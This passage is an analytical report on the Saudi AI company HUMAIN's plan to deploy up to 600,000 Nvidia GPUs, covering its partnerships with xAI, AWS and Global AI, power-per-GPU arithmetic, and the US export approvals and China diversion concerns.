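# HUMAIN's November 2025 plan to deploy up to 600,000 Nvidia GPUs

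## HUMAIN, Nvidia's chips and the first agreement of May 2025

HUMAIN is a Saudi AI company that plans to deploy up to 600,000 Nvidia GPUs in Saudi Arabia and the United States over three years. HUMAIN (2025) announced the plan on 19 November 2025 at an investment forum in Washington, when the company was six months old. The number drew attention because it was more than double the 260,000 Nvidia GPUs that South Korea's government and some of its largest companies had agreed to deploy that autumn. In *Korea Joins AI Industrial Revolution*, Martin ranked the South Korean programme among the largest national investments of its kind.

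### The company and its owners

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund (PIF), launched HUMAIN on 12 May 2025, a day before US President Donald Trump arrived in Riyadh. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both the fund and the company. According to PIF's *HRH Crown Prince launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse* (2025), HUMAIN's job is to bring together the kingdom's data-centre projects and buy the hardware for them. Its chief executive is Tareq Amin, a former Aramco executive who has also led the Japanese phone operator Rakuten Mobile.

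On 1 November 2026 the state oil company Aramco completed a deal for 49% of HUMAIN, and PIF kept 51%. Aramco is contributing about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, plus AI, computing and digital assets, according to Abdel Azim (2026), in *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*. HUMAIN remains under state control because the Saudi state controls both shareholders.

HUMAIN sells data-centre capacity, cloud computing, AI models and applications. Its best-known model is ALLaM, an Arabic large language model that HUMAIN designed to beat competitors on Arabic tasks and avoid culturally and politically sensitive subjects. ALLaM powers a chatbot, HUMAIN Chat. The company also sells Horizon computers and an AI operating system, HUMAIN One. But Kahn (2025), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang earnings call namechecked Saudi AI company Humain*, thought HUMAIN's biggest impact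 might come from building data centres and leasing them to cloud companies and AI developers.

HUMAIN wants to supply 6% of the world's AI computing power by 2034, which Kahn reckoned would put it third behind the United States and China, though this ranking compares a company with countries. Hancock (2026), in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*, reported from official figures that Saudi data centres of every kind had a capacity of 467 megawatts in the first quarter of 2026. Alshehri, AlFattani and colleagues at the Saudi energy research centre KAPSARC counted more than 111,900 megawatts worldwide in 2024, so the Saudi share was roughly 0.4%.

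The 6% also depends on a guess about how much AI data centre capacity the rest of the world will have. HUMAIN's target for 2034 is a little over 6 gigawatts, which is 6% only if the world's AI data centres then total about 100 gigawatts, nearly as much as all data centres combined in 2024.

### Clusters, megawatts and the name "GB300"

A GPU (graphics processing unit) does many calculations in parallel, but training a leading AI model takes far more of them than one chip can do, so operators wire thousands of GPUs into a cluster and split the work among them. The GPUs constantly exchange intermediate results, so a slow network slows the whole cluster. In Nvidia's current racks, each GPU can exchange 1.8 terabytes a second with its neighbours, counting both directions, over a link called NVLink. Between racks, each GPU gets 800 gigabits a second in each direction, about a ninth of the speed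 inside the rack, over Ethernet or InfiniBand, a networking technology common in supercomputers.

People in the industry measure such sites in megawatts because a site's electricity supply is fixed, while its owners replace the chips every few years. A count of GPUs from one generation is a poor guide to the next. According to Nvidia's specifications for its Blackwell Ultra GPU, a Hopper GPU drew up to 700 watts, a Blackwell up to 1,200, and a Blackwell Ultra draws up to 1,400. A megawatt can therefore power half as many Blackwell Ultras as Hoppers. In 8-bit arithmetic, a Blackwell Ultra is 2.5 times as fast as a Hopper for twice the power. Nvidia advertises a 7.5-fold gain, but that compares 4-bit arithmetic on the new chip with 8-bit arithmetic on the old one.

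A megawatt figure can mean the IT load, which is the power the computers draw, or it can also include cooling and electrical losses. Announcements often leave this unclear.

Nvidia uses the name GB300 for more than one product. The basic part is the Blackwell Ultra GPU, two pieces of silicon that work as one processor. Nvidia joins two of these GPUs to one Grace central processor and calls the result a Grace Blackwell Ultra superchip. Thirty-six superchips go into a GB300 NVL72, a liquid-cooled rack that holds 72 GPUs and 36 central processors. On its product page, Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a superchip in a workstation that fits beside a desk.

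Companies use "GB300" to mean either one GPU or a superchip with two, so a buyer who announces 10,000 GB300s might be getting 10,000 GPUs or 20,000. The US export approval of November 2025, which covered the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, is ambiguous in the same way.

### The agreement of 13 May 2025

HUMAIN's first agreement with Nvidia came the day after HUMAIN's launch, during Trump's visit. HUMAIN would build "AI factories", Nvidia's term for large AI data centres, in Saudi Arabia with a projected capacity of up to 500 megawatts. It would install "several hundred thousand" of Nvidia's most advanced GPUs in them over five years. The first phase would be "an 18,000 NVIDIA GB300 Grace Blackwell AI supercomputer" with InfiniBand networking (Nvidia, 2025).

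Under the agreement, HUMAIN would also install Omniverse, Nvidia's platform for simulating factories, warehouses and robots, and the two companies would train thousands of Saudi developers. In a parallel release, Nvidia (2025) announced separate plans with two other Saudi bodies. The Saudi Data and AI Authority, a government agency, would deploy up to 5,000 Blackwell GPUs, and Aramco Digital would develop its own computing infrastructure.

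Neither company gave a price, a delivery schedule or a site. Nvidia attached the usual legal notice that its forward-looking statements "are not guarantees of future performance". The chips needed US export approval, which did not come until November. Nvidia's shares rose by as much as 6.4% on the news of the agreement.

Nvidia's phrase could mean that the first phase had either 18,000 or 36,000 GPUs. The Decoder's report that week, *Nvidia will supply advanced chips for Saudi Arabia’s Humain AI project*, described the order as 18,000 units of the "GB300 Grace Blackwell processor", which suggests superchips and hence 36,000 GPUs. Rack sizes do not help to settle the number, since both totals fill a whole number of racks, but the site's power capacity does. Amin told the Financial Times, in an interview that EnterpriseAM summarised, that the first site would be a 50-megawatt data centre with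 18,000 Nvidia chips.

| Meaning of "18,000 GB300s" | GPUs | NVL72 racks | Power available per GPU at 50 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single GPUs | 18,000 | 250 | about 2,800 W |
| Superchips with two GPUs each | 36,000 | 500 | about 1,400 W |

A Blackwell Ultra GPU alone can draw 1,400 watts. The larger count would leave no power for the central processors, the network or the cooling, so the smaller count fits much better. A later HUMAIN plan also supports the smaller count, though it includes some next-generation chips. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company equated 84 megawatts with about 27,000 GPUs, or roughly 3,100 watts each.

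By August 2025, however, HUMAIN had begun building in Riyadh and Dammam. Capacity's *How Humain plans to use US chips* (2025) put the initial capacity at up to 100 megawatts, which would be enough for 36,000 GPUs. But HUMAIN was buying from several US chipmakers for those sites, so Nvidia's chips may not have used all of that power. In its November announcement, HUMAIN wrote of "approximately 18,000 NVIDIA GB300 GPUs", which is probably the closest the public record comes to an answer.

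The same arithmetic casts some doubt on the agreement's figure of "several hundred thousand" GPUs. At 2,800 watts per GPU, 500 megawatts supports about 180,000 GPUs, and at HUMAIN's later ratio about 160,000. Reaching 300,000 would leave under 1,700 watts for each, barely more than the maximum power of the chip alone. Later generations are unlikely to close the gap if power per GPU keeps rising as it has since Hopper. Either the figure was imprecise, or Nvidia and HUMAIN expected the sites to grow beyond 500 megawatts.

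### The other chipmakers

In the same week of May 2025, HUMAIN also made a $10 billion agreement with AMD, Nvidia's chief rival in GPUs, to deploy 500 megawatts of computing on AMD's chips within five years, the same capacity as Nvidia's allotment. At first it was unclear whether AMD would invest money or just sell chips. A month later the two companies presented the project as a joint venture, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN & AMD target 6GW of AI compute by 2034*, and their chief executives hinted that it would use AMD's new MI350 chips.

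Qualcomm, better known for phone processors, agreed to supply its AI200 and AI250 chips for another 200 megawatts, starting in 2026.

Unlike these, HUMAIN's partnership with the US startup Groq was already running a service in 2025. Groq makes chips for inference, the work of running a trained model to answer requests. The two companies operated a hub in Saudi Arabia that they called the world's largest for inference, with users in more than 130 countries. In Semafor's *PIF's AI unit has already sold out its data center capacity*, Amin said he wanted to expand the hub because demand had exceeded capacity.

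These agreements matter to the Nvidia plan because all the chips need land, grid connections, money and customers from HUMAIN. Nvidia's 500 megawatts, AMD's 500 and Qualcomm's 200 add up to 1,200, more than two and a half times the combined capacity of all data centres in the kingdom in early 2026. If HUMAIN builds more slowly than it hopes, any capacity it gives to AMD will be unavailable for Nvidia's GPUs. By September 2026 HUMAIN had already deployed facilities with technology from all three companies, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle*.

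### The case for building in Saudi Arabia

For the Saudi government, data centres are a way to earn money from something other than oil exports. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, says in Goldman's *Saudi Arabia wants to build its post-oil future* (2025) that Saudi leaders "really believe the promises of Silicon Valley executives" and expect early investment to bring in sizeable income later. Some of the demand is local, because Saudi law requires companies, including foreign ones, to store personal and financial data on computers inside the country. But local demand would hardly use gigawatts of capacity, so HUMAIN's plan depends on foreign customers choosing Saudi Arabia over sites nearer home.

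Amin's argument starts with energy, which he calls the biggest constraint on AI infrastructure worldwide. In an interview for Oxford Business Group's *Essential partners*, he listed the kingdom's advantages as low-cost power, available land, good connections abroad and accommodating regulation. Because the Saudi grid can already deliver the electricity, HUMAIN does not have to build its own substations, and Amin told CNN, in remarks that TahawulTech reported, that this had saved 18 months. The pitch also includes quick permits. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, accepted that Gulf states have this advantage but attributed it to authoritarian rule, which she saw as a reason for the United States to be careful about what it sold them.

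The most repeated claim is a 30% cost advantage. It comes in two versions, both from sellers of computing capacity or chips. In the first, which Kahn attributed to Saudi Arabia, the kingdom can serve AI software for 30% less than the same processing would cost in the United States. In the second, Amin and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, committed their joint venture to cutting AI developers' total cost of ownership by 30%. This measure includes buying and running the equipment, so the saving could come partly from AMD's chips and have little to do with Saudi Arabia.

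The outside support is narrower and concerns only the price of electricity. The consulting firm Roland Berger found that commercial electricity in Saudi Arabia costs 30 to 50% less than the global average. Middle East Eye's *Saudi Arabia's unbeatable AI pitch* cited that finding alongside a similar pitch from Aramco's chief executive, Amin Nasser. Electricity is only part of the cost of computing, so this finding doesn't establish the other 30% figure.

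HUMAIN's agreement with AMD gives a rough sense of electricity's share of the cost. It puts the price at $10 billion for 500 megawatts, or $20,000 per kilowatt. One kilowatt running continuously uses 8,760 kilowatt-hours a year. At an illustrative price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that comes to about $4,400 over five years, or 18% of the combined bill. Halving the price of electricity would therefore save about 9%. For HUMAIN to reach 30%, most of the saving would have to come from cheaper construction, an earlier start, or capital on easier terms than a private developer could get. If the chips were more expensive, cheap power would save an even smaller share of the bill.

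## The November 2025 announcement and its partners: xAI, AWS and Global AI

On 19 November 2025, six months after its first agreement with Nvidia, HUMAIN announced a plan to deploy more GPUs in less time and to expand into a second country. The same day, it announced agreements with three American companies: Elon Musk's AI company xAI, Amazon's cloud business Amazon Web Services (AWS), and Global AI, which builds AI data centres.

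### The terms of the plan

HUMAIN announced "plans to deploy up to 600,000" units of Nvidia's technology over three years. "Up to" sets no minimum, so installing 60,000 would still be consistent with the announcement. HUMAIN gave no price, order or delivery schedule, and didn't divide the total between Saudi Arabia and the United States. It warned that actual results might "differ materially" and said it had no obligation to update its statements. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called AI essential infrastructure but didn't promise supply. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA* overstated HUMAIN's commitment by ranking the plan among the world's largest "committed" projects of its kind.

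It is a little unclear what the 600,000 figure counts. HUMAIN wrote "600,000 GPUs" in the summary at the top of its release but "600,000 AI infrastructure technologies" in the first paragraph, which could also mean superchips with two GPUs each. HUMAIN probably meant GPUs, since it would have had good reason to advertise the larger number if it had planned 1.2 million of them.

| | May 2025 | November 2025 |
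|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPUs | "several hundred thousand" | up to 600,000 |
| Period | five years, to 2030 | three years, to late 2028 |
| Location | Saudi Arabia | Saudi Arabia and the United States |
| Power | up to 500 MW | no figure |
| First cluster | 18,000 GB300s | the same cluster, now with xAI as partner |

To reach 600,000 GPUs on the new timetable, HUMAIN would have to deploy an average of 200,000 a year. The announcement gave no power figure, but at roughly 3,100 watts per GPU, the ratio in the October 2026 plan that EconoTimes reported, 600,000 GPUs would need almost 1,900 megawatts, nearly four times the limit in the May agreement. Building some of the sites in the United States would take part of that load off the Saudi grid, but HUMAIN didn't say how much.

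As part of the plan, HUMAIN also intends to train HUMAIN Chat with Nemotron, Nvidia's family of open models, and to use Nvidia's Omniverse software to build detailed simulations of Saudi Arabia's largest construction projects.

### xAI: a 500-megawatt site without a location

xAI develops the Grok models and the chatbot of the same name. HUMAIN (2025) signed a framework agreement with it, meaning one that sets out what the two sides intend and leaves binding orders to later contracts. They would jointly develop a network of data centres in Saudi Arabia, including one of more than 500 megawatts. That site alone would exceed the capacity of all the kingdom's data centres in early 2026, and it would be xAI's first large deployment outside the United States.

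HUMAIN gave no location, chip count or opening date for the site. xAI's announcement, *Grok goes Global with KSA* (2025), gave none of these details and also left out the 500-megawatt figure. Musk said on stage at the forum that the first phase would be 50 megawatts, according to Argaam's *xAI, NVIDIA, HUMAIN to build 500-MW data center in Saudi Arabia* (2025).

This first phase is probably the 18,000-GPU cluster from May, since Amin had also put that cluster at 50 megawatts and HUMAIN now named xAI as its partner in launching it. If so, the xAI agreement gave the first phase a user but added no chips. That week's US export approval, for the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, would cover the first phase but fall far short of a full 500-megawatt site.

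It's less clear who would own what. Middle East AI News' *xAI to build 500MW Saudi AI data centre with HUMAIN* reports that xAI will deploy the 18,000 GPUs, but HUMAIN's phrase about a partner in "launching" them doesn't make clear who buys them. Kahn reported that Huang told investors Nvidia had used its relationship with Musk to bring the project to Saudi Arabia, so that HUMAIN could be "hosting" xAI. A host normally owns the building and supplies the power. Some hosts also own the computers and rent them out, while others have tenants provide their own. Most likely, HUMAIN would own the site, xAI would train and run Grok there, and both would help operate it, with ownership of the chips left to a later contract.

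The agreement also covers the use of Grok throughout Saudi Arabia. HUMAIN would build the model into its HUMAIN One platform and offer it to government bodies and companies as part of what the partners called a "unified national AI layer". Neither partner gave a price or number of users, or explained how Grok would be used alongside ALLaM, the Arabic model that HUMAIN designed to avoid sensitive subjects. By contrast, the European Commission was investigating Grok over sexualised deepfake images by February 2026, according to Semafor's *Saudi’s HUMAIN invests $3B in Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026).

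#### The $3 billion investment

In February 2026 HUMAIN announced that it had invested $3 billion in xAI. It had bought the shares in xAI's last funding round before Musk's SpaceX acquired xAI early that month, and they then became SpaceX shares. Bloomberg put the stake at about 0.24% of the merged company, according to Circuit's *Saudi Arabia’s Humain took $3 billion stake in xAI*. At the merged company's $1.25 trillion valuation, that stake was worth about $3 billion, the same amount HUMAIN said it had invested.

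When SpaceX filed to sell shares to the public in May 2026, it gave no details of its Gulf investors because their stakes fell below the reporting thresholds, according to Semafor's *Gulf’s SpaceX investors could be set for windfall following IPO* (2026). PIF later disclosed a SpaceX stake of $26 billion. HUMAIN's shares can explain only a small part of that holding, because 0.24% of SpaceX would be worth $26 billion only if the company were worth nearly $11 trillion. Amin called the xAI investment "a home run" in an interview with Martin (2026), in *Saudi AI firm HUMAIN to launch giant global VC fund this year*.

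The investment made HUMAIN a small shareholder in xAI, its intended customer. It may have improved relations between the two companies, but a stake of that size doesn't give HUMAIN the power to make xAI rent a data centre. When announcing the investment, HUMAIN also described the November agreement more firmly than before, writing that the two sides had "committed to" more than 500 megawatts, but it reported no site, contract or start of work.

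#### Signs of construction

As of December 2026 there is no public sign that anyone has begun building the 500-megawatt site. HUMAIN has started work elsewhere with the Saudi developer DataVolt, on a campus at Oxagon, the industrial district of the Neom development on the Red Sea. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* gives 2028 as the date for the first 100 megawatts. The campus could eventually reach 1.5 gigawatts, enough to include xAI. But xAI had not signed up there by October 2026, since Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) reports that the first customer is Nebius, a Dutch AI cloud company that signed a preliminary agreement that month for up to 50 megawatts.

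That same month HUMAIN planned another 50 megawatts of Nvidia capacity for a US customer it did not name, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The size matches Musk's first phase, but that is weak evidence of a connection with xAI.

xAI's need for Saudi capacity may also have shrunk. By June 2026 its two large data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, were serving a competitor: Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) and its companion page, *Colossus 2* (2026), both list Anthropic as the user. Anthropic is paying SpaceX $15 billion a year for computing through May 2029, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*, where the analysts described the capacity as having been dormant. A company with computers to spare at home has little reason to rent more abroad.

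The Anthropic contract could also help HUMAIN. If Anthropic fills the Memphis sites, xAI will need somewhere else to train Grok, and SpaceX may want still more capacity to rent out. But after a year without a named site, the first explanation looks more likely.

### AWS: the AI Zone and the cloud region

AWS has two projects in Saudi Arabia with similar names and almost the same cost. The older one is a cloud region, a group of data centres from which AWS sells its usual services. AWS announced it in March 2024, more than a year before HUMAIN existed. Amazon's *AWS to launch an infrastructure region in the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* gives the planned investment as more than $5.3 billion. The region is due to open in December 2026, and Amazon said at the end of August that it was on track.

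The other project is the "AI Zone", a data centre in Riyadh for training and running AI models, which AWS is developing with HUMAIN. The two companies first announced it in May 2025 with a plan to invest "$5 billion-plus", according to Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN announce groundbreaking AI Zone to accelerate AI adoption*. This money is separate from the $5.3 billion for the cloud region. Arab News' *Why Amazon is betting big on Saudi Arabia's AI ambitions* also counts the two sums separately, but it calls the cloud region an "AI region", which is easy to confuse with the AI Zone.

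By November, Amazon was describing the $5 billion as a joint plan that also covered AWS services and worker training. An unknown part will therefore go to things other than chips and buildings, and neither company has said how much each will pay.

#### Whose chips, and which chips

In November, HUMAIN and Amazon both said the AI Zone would have up to 150,000 chips, but their same-day announcements described the chips differently. HUMAIN said AWS would deploy and manage Nvidia GPUs. Amazon used the term "AI accelerators", which covers a broader range of chips built for AI work, and said they would include both Nvidia's GB300s and Amazon's own Trainium chips. Kahn reported the deal as 150,000 Nvidia chips, matching HUMAIN's description.

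Amazon's version is more credible. AWS would run the chips and has an obvious interest in using its own. HUMAIN also took part in Amazon's release, which quotes Amin and lists HUMAIN's head of communications as the press contact. An AWS update in August 2026 again included Trainium. The 150,000 is therefore an upper limit on the number of Nvidia GPUs, and the real figure could be far lower, since neither company has published the mix.

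The companies also did not say who would own the chips. Amazon said both partners planned to "provide, deploy and manage" them, while HUMAIN described only AWS as deploying and managing them. Tanuja Randery, who runs AWS in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, credited HUMAIN with "local expertise and investment", which suggests that HUMAIN will pay for at least part of the project. Amin spoke of a "groundbreaking commercial model" without explaining it.

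Saudi organisations and companies abroad would rent the capacity through AWS products such as Bedrock, which gives customers access to many AI models without having to manage the computers. HUMAIN would resell AWS services, and AWS would become its "preferred AI partner" worldwide. This status is not exclusive, and HUMAIN has continued to sign agreements with other cloud companies, including Nebius.

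#### From 150,000 chips to 50 megawatts

Amazon set a date for the first stage of the AI Zone in August 2026, when it said that AWS and HUMAIN would make up to 50 megawatts available there by 2028. That is a fraction of the computing power the companies announced in November 2025. Developing Telecoms' *AWS expands Humain AI Zone plans, Saudi Arabia cloud region on track* presented the plan as an expansion of the partnership, and in some respects it was, since AWS would also begin offering ALLaM on Bedrock.

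At HUMAIN's October ratio of GPUs to power, 50 megawatts is enough for about 16,000 Nvidia GPUs, or 11% of 150,000. Using a large share of Trainium chips would raise the count if they draw less power, but could hardly raise it to 150,000. Divided among 150,000 accelerators, 50 megawatts is 333 watts each, including networking and other equipment, while a single Blackwell Ultra can draw 1,400 watts.

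AWS and HUMAIN may intend to add the rest later. Amin had called the zone the start of a "multi-gigawatt journey". But the three-year Nvidia plan ends in November 2028, so any later stages would count towards the 600,000 only if they followed the first almost immediately.

### Global AI: a US campus without a size

Global AI, HUMAIN's third partner, is the only one of the three with a project in the United States. It is based in New York, according to Middle East AI News, and describes its business as "sovereign" AI infrastructure, a term companies use for computing that a government or organisation can keep under its own control.

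HUMAIN said it was "forming" a partnership with Global AI to develop large data centres with GB300 systems and Nvidia's Quantum-X800 InfiniBand network. It mentioned a new campus that would serve businesses, public bodies and developers of leading AI models. It did not give the campus's state or site, or any figures for its power, chips or cost. It also did not say which partner would own the buildings or the GPUs, or whether any customer had signed up.

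GPUs that stay in the United States don't need an export licence, so HUMAIN could in principle install them at the campus without waiting for the US government to approve shipments to Saudi Arabia. But HUMAIN would lose the cheap Saudi electricity and quick permits on which Amin had based the company's pitch.

Global AI is also missing from two later accounts of HUMAIN's business. In September 2026 Hancock listed xAI, Nvidia, AWS, Adobe and Cisco among the company's partners, and Martin listed xAI, Groq, Nvidia and Qualcomm. Neither list was meant to be complete, so the omission is only weak evidence that the project has made little progress.

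### How many of the 600,000 GPUs have a place to go

HUMAIN gave GPU counts for only two of the three partnerships: about 18,000 for the first cluster with xAI and up to 150,000 for AWS. These total up to about 168,000, or 28% of the planned 600,000. The other 432,000 or so had no named site or user in the November announcements.

The true share could be higher or lower. If half of AWS's accelerators were Trainium chips, the total would fall to 93,000. But HUMAIN gave no chip count for the full xAI site, and 500 megawatts would support about 160,000 GPUs at the company's later ratio of GPUs to megawatts. That figure would include the first 18,000 if they belong to the same site.

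| Assumption | Nvidia GPUs | Share of 600,000 |
|---|---|---|
| First xAI cluster only | 18,000 | 3% |
| First xAI cluster, and AWS with half Trainium | 93,000 | about 16% |
| First xAI cluster, and AWS with Nvidia GPUs only | 168,000 | 28% |
| Full 500 MW xAI site, and AWS with Nvidia GPUs only | about 310,000 | about 52% |

Even the most generous of these cases leaves about 290,000 GPUs for Global AI's campus and for sites that HUMAIN had not announced. Those GPUs would need roughly 900 megawatts.

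All of these sums except the first also assume that AWS's chips count towards HUMAIN's total, which HUMAIN never said. HUMAIN wrote that it would deploy the 600,000 and that AWS would deploy the 150,000, and it described the partnerships only as "aligned" with the Nvidia plan. If the AWS chips are extra, the only GPUs in the plan with both a stated number and a named partner in November 2025 were the 18,000 that HUMAIN had already announced in May.

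## US export approvals from November 2025 to November 2026

Nvidia needed permission from the US government to ship GPUs to Saudi Arabia, including the first 18,000. HUMAIN received permission on 19 November 2025, the day it announced the 600,000-GPU plan, but only for the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. No further approval for the company had become public by early December 2026.

### Why chips for Saudi Arabia need a licence

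The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces export controls for the US Commerce Department. It requires a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to certain countries, to send them from one foreign country to another, or to transfer them within a foreign country. HUMAIN's planned US sites need no licence because installing GPUs in the United States involves none of these.

The Bureau of Industry and Security sorts countries into lettered groups and ties its licence requirements to them. *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* lists Saudi Arabia in D:3, for chemical and biological weapons, and D:4, for missile technology. Neither listing concerns AI, and Saudi Arabia was already in both groups in the 2011 edition.

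The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted the sale of AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later, it extended the licence requirement to more country groups, including D:4, which covers Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS said its aim was still to keep the technology from China's military, and it was treating the Gulf as a possible route to China.

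### From the Diffusion Rule to the approval

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have sorted countries into tiers, required export licences worldwide, and controlled the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some advanced models. Exporters were to comply with most of it from 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. On 13 May, the day HUMAIN and Nvidia announced their first agreement, BIS said it would not enforce the rule.

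Exports to HUMAIN still required a license after that decision, because BIS continued to enforce the 2023 requirement for countries in D:4. The company was waiting for clearance in late October, when Amin said he was confident of getting it after giving US officials detailed guarantees. One was that HUMAIN would not buy equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, according to Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025).

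The approval came three weeks later, as Trump and the crown prince presided over the investment forum in Washington. The Daily Tribune's *Saudi AI firm Humain inks Nvidia deal as US allows chip sales* reports that the two governments said they had signed a "strategic artificial intelligence partnership". The partnership provided political backing, but the US Department of Commerce gave the permission to buy chips. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* reports that HUMAIN and the Emirati AI company G42 each received approval for the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s.

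Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the US Department of Commerce did not specify. It said BIS was discussing them with the companies and would monitor compliance. In a January 2026 memo for the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, Mohammed Soliman called this a "vague mandate" and urged the department to publish standards for site security, cybersecurity and preventing leaks of technology. G42 had named the compliance framework that would govern its chips, according to Middle East AI News' *US approves up to 70,000 advanced AI chips for G42, HUMAIN*. HUMAIN's only specific public commitment appears to be the promise about Huawei.

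Accounts also differed on how final the approval was. Amin wrote that HUMAIN had received "the full export control approvals", while Al Majalla's *Buying a brain* described a preliminary White House approval, with the licence still to come. The department's statement that it "has authorized" the exports is closer to Amin's account. But the conditions were still under discussion, so HUMAIN may not have been allowed to take delivery immediately.

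### How far 35,000 GB300s would go

The 35,000 approved chips make up 5.8% of the planned 600,000 GPUs if each GB300 is one GPU, or 11.7% if the department meant superchips with two GPUs each. The department called them "Nvidia Blackwell chips", which suggests single GPUs. Soliman considered the number modest compared with the roughly 500,000 chips in a gigawatt of computing capacity. At that ratio, 35,000 chips would need 70 megawatts, or almost 110 megawatts at HUMAIN's October 2026 ratio.

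The word "equivalent" makes this a limit on computing power, and Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) also reported it that way. The department didn't say how it would compare chips, but the most likely unit is "total processing performance" (TPP). BIS asks companies applying to export AI chips to add up the TPP of every chip, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations.

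TPP combines a chip's peak speed with the length of the numbers it works on:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can do each second. The formula multiplies it by 2 because each step counts as two operations. When a chip can work at several bit lengths, BIS uses whichever gives the highest TPP. A Blackwell Ultra GPU can do about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 60,000. Its 8-bit speed of about 5,000 trillion gives only 40,000, so BIS uses the 4-bit figure. HUMAIN's allowance is therefore about 2.1 billion TPP if a GB300 counts as one GPU.

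Under this measure, a faster successor to the GB300 would use more of the allowance per chip. Other manufacturers' chips might also count towards it. According to The American Bazaar, HUMAIN's joint venture with AMD and Cisco plans to start with a 100-megawatt data centre. If AMD's chips count and deliver similar performance per watt to the GB300, that site could use almost the whole allowance.

HUMAIN's October 2026 plan for about 27,000 more Nvidia GPUs shows how tight the limit is. The table is based on the assumptions that all of them go to Saudi Arabia, that each counts as one Blackwell Ultra, and that no GPUs except the first 18,000 have counted toward the limit.

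| | One GPU per GB300 | Two GPUs per GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs allowed | 35,000 | 70,000 |
| Share of the 600,000 | 5.8% | 11.7% |
| Left after the first 18,000 | 17,000 | 52,000 |
| Left after another 27,000 | 10,000 too few | 25,000 |

On the more likely reading, HUMAIN's limit is 10,000 GPUs too low, and the shortfall would be larger if the next-generation chips in the October plan count for more. But about 16,000 of the new GPUs would be for the unnamed US customer that The National reported. If that customer obtained its own licence, HUMAIN's limit would have room for the remaining 11,000 or so.

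HUMAIN seems unlikely to have a second, unannounced approval. One could exist, because US law generally keeps licence applications confidential, but Amin publicised the first approval immediately and would have good reason to publicise another.

### Whether AWS and xAI need their own licences

The licence requirement applies to AWS and xAI in Saudi Arabia even though they are American companies, because it depends on where the chips go. Amazon's Trainium chips would also need a licence, since BIS sets its thresholds by performance, regardless of manufacturer.

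It remains unclear whose licence would cover chips used by AWS or xAI. The department authorised HUMAIN to "purchase" its 35,000 chips, so GPUs that HUMAIN buys for a site used by either company would probably count towards that number. GPUs that AWS or xAI buys would probably need a separate licence. Microsoft set a precedent for this in November 2025, when it obtained its own licence for the UAE. The American Bazaar noted that G42, Microsoft's main partner there, was absent from the arrangement.

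The number of GPUs HUMAIN can install elsewhere therefore depends partly on who will own the chips at the two Saudi sites, which is unsettled. The AWS project alone could eventually have up to 150,000 accelerators, more than four times HUMAIN's allowance on the single-GPU reading. The project could not go ahead at that size under the November 2025 approval. Neither AWS nor xAI appears to have announced a licence for Saudi Arabia.

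### The dispute over China

Critics of chip sales to the Gulf worry that someone could ship the chips on to China, or that Chinese companies could rent them over the internet. Licences for G42 were contentious partly because the company might serve Chinese customers, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, cited "reported concerns about the diversion of sensitive technology to China" when she objected to G42's treatment.

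Those complaints were about the UAE, but Saudi Arabia also has close ties with China. China is its largest trading partner, and Huawei opened a group of cloud data centres in Riyadh in 2023. HUMAIN has promised not to buy from Huawei, but that excludes only one Chinese supplier and does not stop HUMAIN from renting GPUs to Chinese customers. Amin's unpublished guarantees may address such rentals.

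Remote use of the GPUs is probably harder to police than physical diversion. An inspector can check whether a rack of GPUs is still in place, but finding out who is using it requires access to customer records, and a Chinese company could rent through a subsidiary with an unfamiliar name.

The Trump administration argues that the United States gains if other countries build on American technology. In November 2025, the US Department of Commerce said the approvals would promote "continued American AI dominance". Soliman, who supports the sales, argues that leadership in AI depends on the total computing power available, so the United States should add to its own by building with partners abroad. He says American companies could then use Gulf data centres to serve Asia and Africa, giving countries there an alternative to Chinese technology.

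This argument works only if the United States and its partners control who uses the chips. A Saudi data centre full of Nvidia GPUs adds nothing to America's lead over China if Chinese developers train their models there. Soliman recognises part of this problem in calling for published security standards.

The US government has also been approving chip sales to China itself. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) gives a total almost 26 times HUMAIN's allowance of 35,000 GPUs, although the chips approved for China may have been less powerful. All four Chinese companies highlighted in the committee report that Reuters covered are on the Pentagon's list of alleged military-backed companies. Leakage from HUMAIN's GPUs in Saudi Arabia looks like a smaller risk than direct sales on that scale, though this is unlikely to reassure anyone who opposes both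 kinds of sale.

### The UAE's better terms

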